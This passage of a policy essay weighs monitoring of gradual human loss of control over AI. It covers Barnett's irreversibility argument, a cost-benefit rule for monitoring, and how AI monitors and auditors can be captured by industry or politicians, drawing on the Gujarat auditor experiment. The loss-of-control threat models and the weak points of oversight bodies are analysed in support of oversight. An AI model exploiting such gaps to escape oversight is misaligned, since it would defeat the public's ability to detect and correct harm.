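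Niestadt reports that the Commission expected the delay to save businesses €68 million to €204 million a year, or 15 to 45 cents per EU resident. It expected to save them more, about €223 million, by ending companies' duty to teach their staff about AI, although the final law kept a weaker version of that duty. Industry groups welcomed the delay, while consumer and civil rights groups objected. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, which might have weighed the savings against what people would lose by waiting.

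The postponement supports the critics' warning about legislating before the details are ready, but the EU's reason for it was not that the risks had turned out to be small. The delay also makes human influence harder to study, since some records that developers would have had to keep from August 2026 may now not exist until 2028.

### Evidence that critics want too

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to gather more evidence. They recommend monitoring how people use AI and how it fails, and propose judging every AI policy partly by how much governments would learn from it. They list early warning systems, reporting of harmful events and protection for whistleblowers among the policies that would help however AI turns out. They also note that a well-known database of AI incidents relies on news reports and so includes only what journalists found newsworthy,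 which resembles the usual criticism of fire-alarm monitoring.

Other advocates of light regulation agree in part. Thierer told Congress that new federal transparency rules might be necessary and suggested giving the government's AI testing center, then called CAISI, more authority and money. The International Center for Law & Economics wants agencies to let firms try out AI under waivers and pilot programs while the agencies collect evidence about its risks and benefits. AI companies have asked for one federal transparency rule to replace several state ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026).

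In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), Thierer proposed that Congress pause new AI regulation for a "learning period". Legislators will learn little about human influence during such a pause unless someone measures it, for example by counting how often caseworkers overrule their AI systems. Police-patrol monitoring is therefore compatible with a moratorium on restrictions, and may even be necessary for legislators to learn from one.

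### The reply from irreversibility

Waiting for evidence is reasonable if a government can still act when the evidence arrives. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* report, by Singer and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may get stuck with policies that don't work if they act too early, or may leave society exposed to serious harm if they act too late. The report describes California's SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because it produces evidence that later laws can use. The State Assembly's analysis of the bill had earlier quoted the *International AI Safety Report* on the same problem.

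*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that the period for effective action may be short. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development even if they all came to want to. The paper imagines an international agreement that would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and monitor the data centers where large runs take place. It identifies 15 developments that could make such an agreement much harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

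| Barnett's rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Almost impossible to reverse** | 5 | More efficient training methods, the release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| **Difficult** | 6 | AI chips in too many places to track, society's dependence on AI |
| **Reversible** | 4 | AI companies' political influence, states' refusal to allow inspections |

Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but a few chips can run it afterward. The best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer cannot prove to a suspicious rival that no copy remains.

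The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability also keeps falling, by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year according to estimates Barnett cites. Even at the slowest of these rates, a model that now takes 10²⁶ calculations to train would take about a ninth as many in two years. A new company could then build an equally capable model without coming under California's law, whose threshold is 10²⁶ calculations.

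Kapoor and Narayanan also expect dangerous abilities to spread within months. They conclude that restrictions on who may have powerful AI will keep failing, so governments should make society more resilient instead. Barnett concludes from the same trend that governments should prepare restrictions while they can still enforce them.

Barnett's argument is about governments' power over AI development, which differs from residents' influence over a city council. The two overlap in the item on dependence, where Barnett cites Kulveit and colleagues for the point that the more companies and public services rely on AI, the more it would cost them to stop using it. Lake County's permit office, whose drainage experts have retired, has the same problem on a small scale. The ratings are Barnett's own judgments, though, and the paper does not estimate the "relatively small costs today" it refers to.

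Some of Barnett's recommendations closely resemble the monitoring in earlier sections, such as compulsory reports on AI capabilities and incidents, whistleblower protection, and resident inspectors. Others go much further. Future AI chips would have to report their location constantly to keep working. To enforce limits on research, governments might regularly interview researchers about their work, and internet providers might look for data traffic that suggests a secret training run.

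Barnett writes that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. For people worried about losing control, this is a reason to build the infrastructure now, but for Kapoor and Narayanan it is a reason for suspicion, because a government with the tools for a ban can impose one more easily. The drawbacks of a law that requires only reports therefore aren't completely separate from the drawbacks of restrictions.

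Barnett also warns that no reliable indicator will mark a point of no return, and therefore recommends acting early instead of waiting for a signal. If Barnett is right, both the case for patrols and the case for waiting are weaker, because a patrol might also miss the last moment when action would work. Even without predicting that moment, a patrol has the advantage of creating records from before most organizations adopt AI, which nobody can collect afterward. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock similarly favor steps that preserve a government's later choices.

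### A break-even rule

A short formula shows how large a loss would have to be for monitoring to pay for itself. Monitoring is worth its cost if

*q* × *d* × *a* × *L* > *C*

- *q* is the chance that a gradual loss of control is under way.
- *d* is the gain in timely detection, meaning how much monitoring raises the chance of noticing the loss in time.
- *a* is the chance that detection leads to effective action.
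- *L* is the loss that such action would avoid, after subtracting what the action itself costs.
- *C* is the cost of monitoring, including false alarms.

The numbers that follow are illustrative. The example is a national program that runs for five years. Inspectors and surveys cost $60 million a year, which is less than the $100 million a year that a draft federal bill would authorize for CAISI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Ten thousand organizations each file four usage reports a year at $500 per report, which adds $20 million a year. Together these cost $400 million over five years.

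False alarms add to the cost. If nothing is wrong, there might still be a 5 percent chance that misleading results prompt the government to impose needless restrictions that cost $4 billion. That adds about $200 million on average and brings *C* to $600 million.

With *q* at 1 percent, *d* at 0.3 and *a* at 0.2, the program has a 0.06 percent chance of preventing a loss. Dividing its $600 million cost by 0.0006 gives $1 trillion, so the program is worth funding only if the avoidable loss is larger than that. A trillion dollars is about $3,000 for every person in the United States. The table changes these inputs to show which ones matter.

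| Case | *q* | *d* | *a* | *C* | *L* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting values** | 1% | 0.3 | 0.2 | $600 million | $1 trillion |
| **Loss less likely** | 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.2 | $600 million | $10 trillion |
| **Loss more likely** | 10% | 0.3 | 0.2 | $600 million | $100 billion |
| **Poor indicators** | 1% | 0.05 | 0.2 | $600 million | $6 trillion |
| **Weak response** | 1% | 0.3 | 0.02 | $600 million | $10 trillion |
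| **Better indicators and response** | 1% | 0.6 | 0.4 | $600 million | $250 billion |
| **False alarm leads to $100 billion of restrictions** | 1% | 0.3 | 0.2 | $5.35 billion | $8.9 trillion |
| **False alarm leads only to a $20 million inspection** | 1% | 0.3 | 0.2 | $401 million | $670 billion |

The last two rows show why it matters whether an alarm leads to restrictions or to a closer look. With the starting values, the chance of a correct alarm is 0.3 percent and the chance of a false one is about 5 percent, so only about one alarm in 18 is correct. A government that imposed restrictions after every alarm would usually be wrong. Checking again first would prevent most of these mistakes, but a second inspection takes time, which could reduce *a* if the loss is hard to reverse.

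The two sides disagree most about *q* and *L*. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of *q* have no solid basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They would also object to multiplying a guess by an enormous loss. Their second objection is persuasive here, because anyone who treats human extinction as an infinite loss can justify a program of any cost, however small *q* is.

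But Narayanan and Kapoor consider slow social harms, such as the concentration of power and the erosion of democracy, more important than an AI takeover, though unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They might therefore accept a higher *q* than the starting value and a much lower *L* than Kulveit and colleagues would. If *q* were 10 percent, an avoidable loss of only $100 billion would justify the program's cost.

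People divide differently over *d* and *a*. Barnett is among those most worried about losing control, but doubts that warnings will arrive in time. Someone who thinks gradual loss of control is very likely may also expect governments to ignore the monitoring results, as Congress ignored early reports about the veterans' hospitals. If *a* is zero, even a perfect indicator is worthless under the rule. Doubling *a* lowers the break-even loss as much as halving the cost of the program would.

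The rule leaves out some benefits and harms. Inspectors would find ordinary mistakes, such as wrongly refused permits, whether or not anyone was losing control. A reassuring result could also save money by making costly restrictions unnecessary. The formula also omits the harm from surveillance, which could be large if the program collected information about individuals.

Postponing the program by a year and running it for four years instead of five would save about $120 million. If organizations became so dependent on AI during that year that *a* fell from 0.2 to 0.15, and the avoidable loss were $1 trillion, the expected cost of waiting would be $150 million, more than the savings. If *a* fell only to 0.18, it would be $60 million, and waiting would be the better choice.

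A government that chose to wait could still record a baseline. Checking 65 decisions in each of 100 offices would take about two inspectors working for a year, or roughly $500,000 at the staff costs assumed above.

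## How monitors can be captured, and what keeps them independent

A baseline survey is useful years later only if people have reason to trust it. The sixth premise of the argument for patrols is that neither the inspected companies nor the politicians in charge of the inspectors can divert the monitoring from its public purpose. Economists and political scientists call this kind of diversion "capture."

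Capture can make monitoring nearly worthless even if its budget stays the same. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that people are losing influence over public offices. If they are, an independent monitor might miss the loss and publish a reassuring report 20 percent of the time. If they are not, it publishes one 95 percent of the time. Someone who reads a reassuring report can lower their estimate of the chance of a loss from 10 percent to about 2 percent. But a captured monitor might publish reassuring reports 90 percent of the time during a loss, and still 95 percent of the time otherwise. Its reassuring report should lower the estimate only to 9.5 percent. Readers who don't know about the capture will still put the chance at about 2 percent, and may dismiss complaints as a result.

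### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The best-known theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

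In Stigler's theory, capture works through Olson's logic of collective action. ProMarket (2021), an economics publication at the University of Chicago, explains that a compact group of producers can organize to lobby, fund campaigns and offer politicians jobs after they leave office. Consumers, who are unorganized and know less about the issue, usually lose.

Another ProMarket essay counts Stigler's famous sentence among the article's weaknesses because it claims too much. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object mainly to the standard of evidence. Stigler advised researchers to work out the purpose of a regulation from who gained by it. But every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

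- say what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the interest of an industry or another group
- show that this group acted deliberately to cause the move, and effectively enough to explain an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss discuss the example of a federal limit on cotton dust. Once the large firms had met the limit, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they liked the rule because it kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might also have survived because of inertia, public support or the many ways to block change in American politics.

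*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in the New Rambler Review, calls Carpenter and Moss's test for capture exceptionally demanding and notes that they doubt any case meets it without controversy. The test will probably miss some real capture, but they accept that risk because they think unfounded accusations are more common.

Moss and Carpenter also treat capture as a matter of degree. A weakly captured regulation does less good than it could but is still better than nothing, while capture is strong if the public would be better off with the regulation abolished or completely replaced. They suspect that strong capture is much rarer. A survey office that published accurate figures with a flattering summary would be weakly captured. If the summary falsely reassured officials and led them to ignore sound complaints, having no survey might be better.

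### Money and future jobs

The hope of a future job can influence an inspector even if nobody offers a bribe. Suppose an AI company pays $380,000 a year more than the inspectorate, and a reputation for leniency raises an inspector's chance of a job there from 5 to 10 percent. Leniency is then worth about $19,000 a year to her on average. The incentive could also favor strictness, because the company may prefer to hire the inspector who found the most faults.

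Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 report on California's AI law, names 18 writers and advisers and discloses where some of them have since gone to work. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another writer, moved from Oxford to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports that the law requires. Two more writers joined Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

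These moves alone are not evidence of capture. The report recommends that California make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, which is not an obvious favor to AI companies, and Chen may have brought expertise that the state lacked. Carpenter and Moss discuss a more suspicious case. A telecommunications commissioner cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left for a senior job at a company the commission regulated. Even there, they consider capture plausible but not proved.

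A compulsory waiting period between the two jobs would weaken the incentive to be lenient. It would also discourage experts from working for the government, which is a serious drawback when so few people can test frontier models.

### Dependence on companies for information

A monitor that can't compel access has to stay on good terms with the companies it examines. A company that dislikes one evaluation can delay access to its next model, answer questions slowly or supply less data. The monitor may respond by choosing gentler tests, even if everything it publishes is true.

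AISI and CAISSI both depend on companies in this way. According to ABC News, leading AI companies agreed under President Biden to share details of their models with the American center. In September 2026 President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary pact, but his administration has not said how it will check what they do. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from AISI this year, but no public evidence shows that this was a punishment or that AISI softened its work in response. Legal powers like those of the EU's AI Office reduce this dependence, but inspectors may still need the company's engineers to explain what they are looking at.

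OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The company may want a friendly tester, a competent one, or one federal tester instead of several state ones. As with the cotton dust rule, we can't tell from a company's support for its overseer whether the overseer serves the company.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and three colleagues, is the fullest interview study of industry influence on American AI policy. Of the 17 policy experts interviewed, 15 said companies influence policy through agenda-setting, 13 through advocacy, 10 through influence over academics, and 9 through managing information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. These are the opinions of a small group, and they fall well short of meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

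Events since 2024 only partly support those worries. States have passed laws on frontier AI, so companies have not prevented regulation altogether, although New York weakened its law's penalties before the law took effect. CAISI's focus on cyberattacks and weapons fits the worry about overemphasis, but a government could honestly consider those the most urgent risks.

### A shared outlook

In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, which had created a commission to regulate railroads. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly "take the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only what one interested observer expected, although writers have often quoted it as proof that the railroads captured the commission.

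The letter still describes a plausible mechanism. Regulators who spend years talking to an industry's experts may come to see its problems as those experts do. Ethics rules about gifts or jobs won't catch this, because the regulators believe what they say. Shared views are also weak evidence of capture, since the industry's experts are sometimes right.

Inspectors of AI use may share the outlook of the people they inspect because they will use AI themselves. An inspector who hasn't written a report without AI for three years may see nothing odd about permit officers who sign files without reading them. An inspectorate could recruit some people who have done permit work by hand. They would know what officers used to notice, but they might exaggerate the danger to protect their former colleagues' jobs.

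### Control by political superiors

Politicians can influence a monitor by choosing its leaders, setting its budget or deciding what it may publish. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

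The Associated Press based its November 8 account of the center's informal reporting line, carried by ABC News, on two former officials who spoke anonymously. Some critics fear that the arrangement will politicize technical decisions and that the center's findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but its statement mentioned the new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that Trump has commissioned from his science advisers.

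No public evidence shows that anyone altered a finding, but outsiders have little to check while the center's findings on particular AI systems stay unpublished. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture applies to political superiors as well as industries. Someone alleging capture could show that publication stopped and that White House officials gained more control, but would still need to show that those officials caused the halt and that the public interest required publication.

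White House control could even protect the center from industry, because a president answers to more people than AI companies do. Another chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* discusses whether executive review can help prevent capture. This protection would be weak if the president and the companies wanted the same thing.

The administration has also kept secret its framework for testing frontier models before release. It finished the framework around August 1, and Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text a month later. The nonprofit argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products, without any legislation authorizing this (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government calls the framework voluntary. More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right have also asked for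 the framework's release (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought they revealed the framework only "very partly". The nonprofit then narrowed its request. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found in response, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was the seven-page framework itself. Most of the others were emails telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government refused despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September.

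The government's letter claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and also cited confidential business information and privileged advice. Some secrecy is easy to justify, since a list of the organizations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would be useful to thieves. The reason for withholding the entire framework is less clear, but outsiders can't judge it without reading the framework. They also can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe, because the test was easy or because officials favored its developer.

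### When the state has to monitor itself

Even a monitor that resisted all these pressures would usually belong to the state, which may itself be becoming less responsive to people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct another can shift the burden instead of removing it. In their example, AI takes over most work and the state supports people with the wealth AI generates. This solves an economic problem, but citizens who once funded the state now depend on it. That gives the state economic leverage over them just as it faces pressure to stop serving their interests.

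This argument also fits monitoring agencies well, although Kulveit and colleagues do not apply it to them. A state that depends less on its citizens probably has less reason to fund an agency that reports bad news about it. Monitoring could therefore fail in the situation it is meant to detect. Unions and newspapers might also watch less carefully if they believed an official body was already doing so.

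The results could even help a government that wanted to ignore its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think officials' ability to question or refuse orders helps tie states to human values. A detailed survey of which departments could run without their staff would show such a government where it could ignore officials who refused.

A state contains people with competing interests. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which even politicians are disconnected from important decisions, so legislators and mayors have a selfish reason to want a warning. Opposition parties would also be glad to publicize bad results. These motives are strongest while elections still decide who governs, which is a reason to establish a monitor early and make its protections hard to repeal. Leaving the monitoring to companies would give the job to organizations that profit from delegating decisions to AI and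 don't face elections.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether changing auditors' incentives could make them more honest. They ran the experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, alongside the trial of extra factory inspections.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the experiment chose and paid private auditors. The system had strong safeguards on paper. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams needed recertification every two years, and it could lose its right to audit if it filed a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors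 were apparently skipping some measurements.

Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new system for two years.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the auditor** | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| **Who paid** | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| **Fee per audit** | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year, then 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
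| **Who checked the readings** | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20 percent without warning |

The colleges never audited these plants themselves, so they did not risk losing business by contradicting an auditor. Toward the end, they also checked a sample of plants under the usual system. In that sample, 29 percent of audits falsely reported readings within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

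Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from choosing more honest firms. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Duflo and colleagues found some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year, and they caution that the results may not apply to other industries. The regulator cooperated, and probably wanted better information. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a willing government can make private auditors more honest, but much weaker evidence about governments that don't want the information.

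### Protecting monitors of AI

If AI companies can choose the auditors that Illinois's new law requires and negotiate the fee, those auditors will have the same reason as Gujarat's to build a reputation for leniency. A public body could assign auditors at random, so that pleasing a company wouldn't bring repeat business. Because few firms can do this work, the body would also have to exclude those that sell other services to the company being audited. Permit inspectors could draw lots too, so that the same person didn't visit Lake County every year.

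A common pool could pay the auditors, so that no developer could reward or punish its own auditor. If five developers each had $20 billion of annual revenue and paid a levy of 0.02 percent, the pool would receive $20 million a year, twice CAISSI's budget. But a legislature that voted on the pool every year could itself threaten the auditors, so a levy fixed for several years would protect them better.

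Repeat checks would help catch dishonest or careless inspectors. Suppose an inspector falsely reports that officers read their files in ten offices, and a second team has a 20 percent chance of rechecking each office. The chance that it rechecks none of the ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Pollution probably changes little in the ten days or so between a pollution audit and a recheck, but permit officers might start reading their files as soon as the first inspector leaves. The second team would therefore need to examine decisions made before the first visit, as well as plant errors of its own.

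The law could require monitors to publish reports on set dates and with set indicators, so that officials could not wait for better news or drop an embarrassing measure. The Gujarat experiment did not examine this problem. If CAISSI had been under such a duty, Congress would not have had to ask whether its silence was deliberate. The law could still let the center withhold instructions for an attack, the identities of people in a survey, or the details of planted errors, which officers could otherwise learn to recognize.

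Finally, monitors could have rivals that answer to different authorities. Congress's audit office could repeat some of the executive branch's tests, and a state university or a foreign institute could repeat others. If three monitors each had an independent 30 percent chance of capture, the chance of all three being captured would be under 3 percent. In practice the chances are linked, because one party may control both Congress and the White House, and all three monitors may get their data from the same company. Rivals therefore need their own legal right to the records. Rივals would also add to the burden on the organizations they inspect, unless they reused the same sample for some of their work.

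### The capture of alarms

A monitor that relies on complaints can still be captured, because well-organized groups can complain most easily. If Lake County's board relied on complaints, it would hear a lot from property developers with lawyers and little from homeowners whose sheds the system had wrongly refused to approve. The board might then adjust the system to suit the developers, even if nobody bribed it.

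AI also makes it easy to fake public concern. A company could generate thousands of differently worded complaints about a competitor or a proposed rule. An agency could demand proof of identity from everyone who complains, but this would discourage workers who fear losing their jobs.

Complaints are still harder to suppress than a survey. One political appointee can cancel a survey or hold back its results, while a company that wanted to stop complaints would have to deter thousands of people. A separate office could therefore collect complaints and compare them with the monitor's findings. If complaints about wrong refusals doubled in counties where the monitor reported no change, an outside auditor should recheck those counties. A lack of complaints would not confirm the monitor's findings, though, since a gradual loss of control may prompt few.
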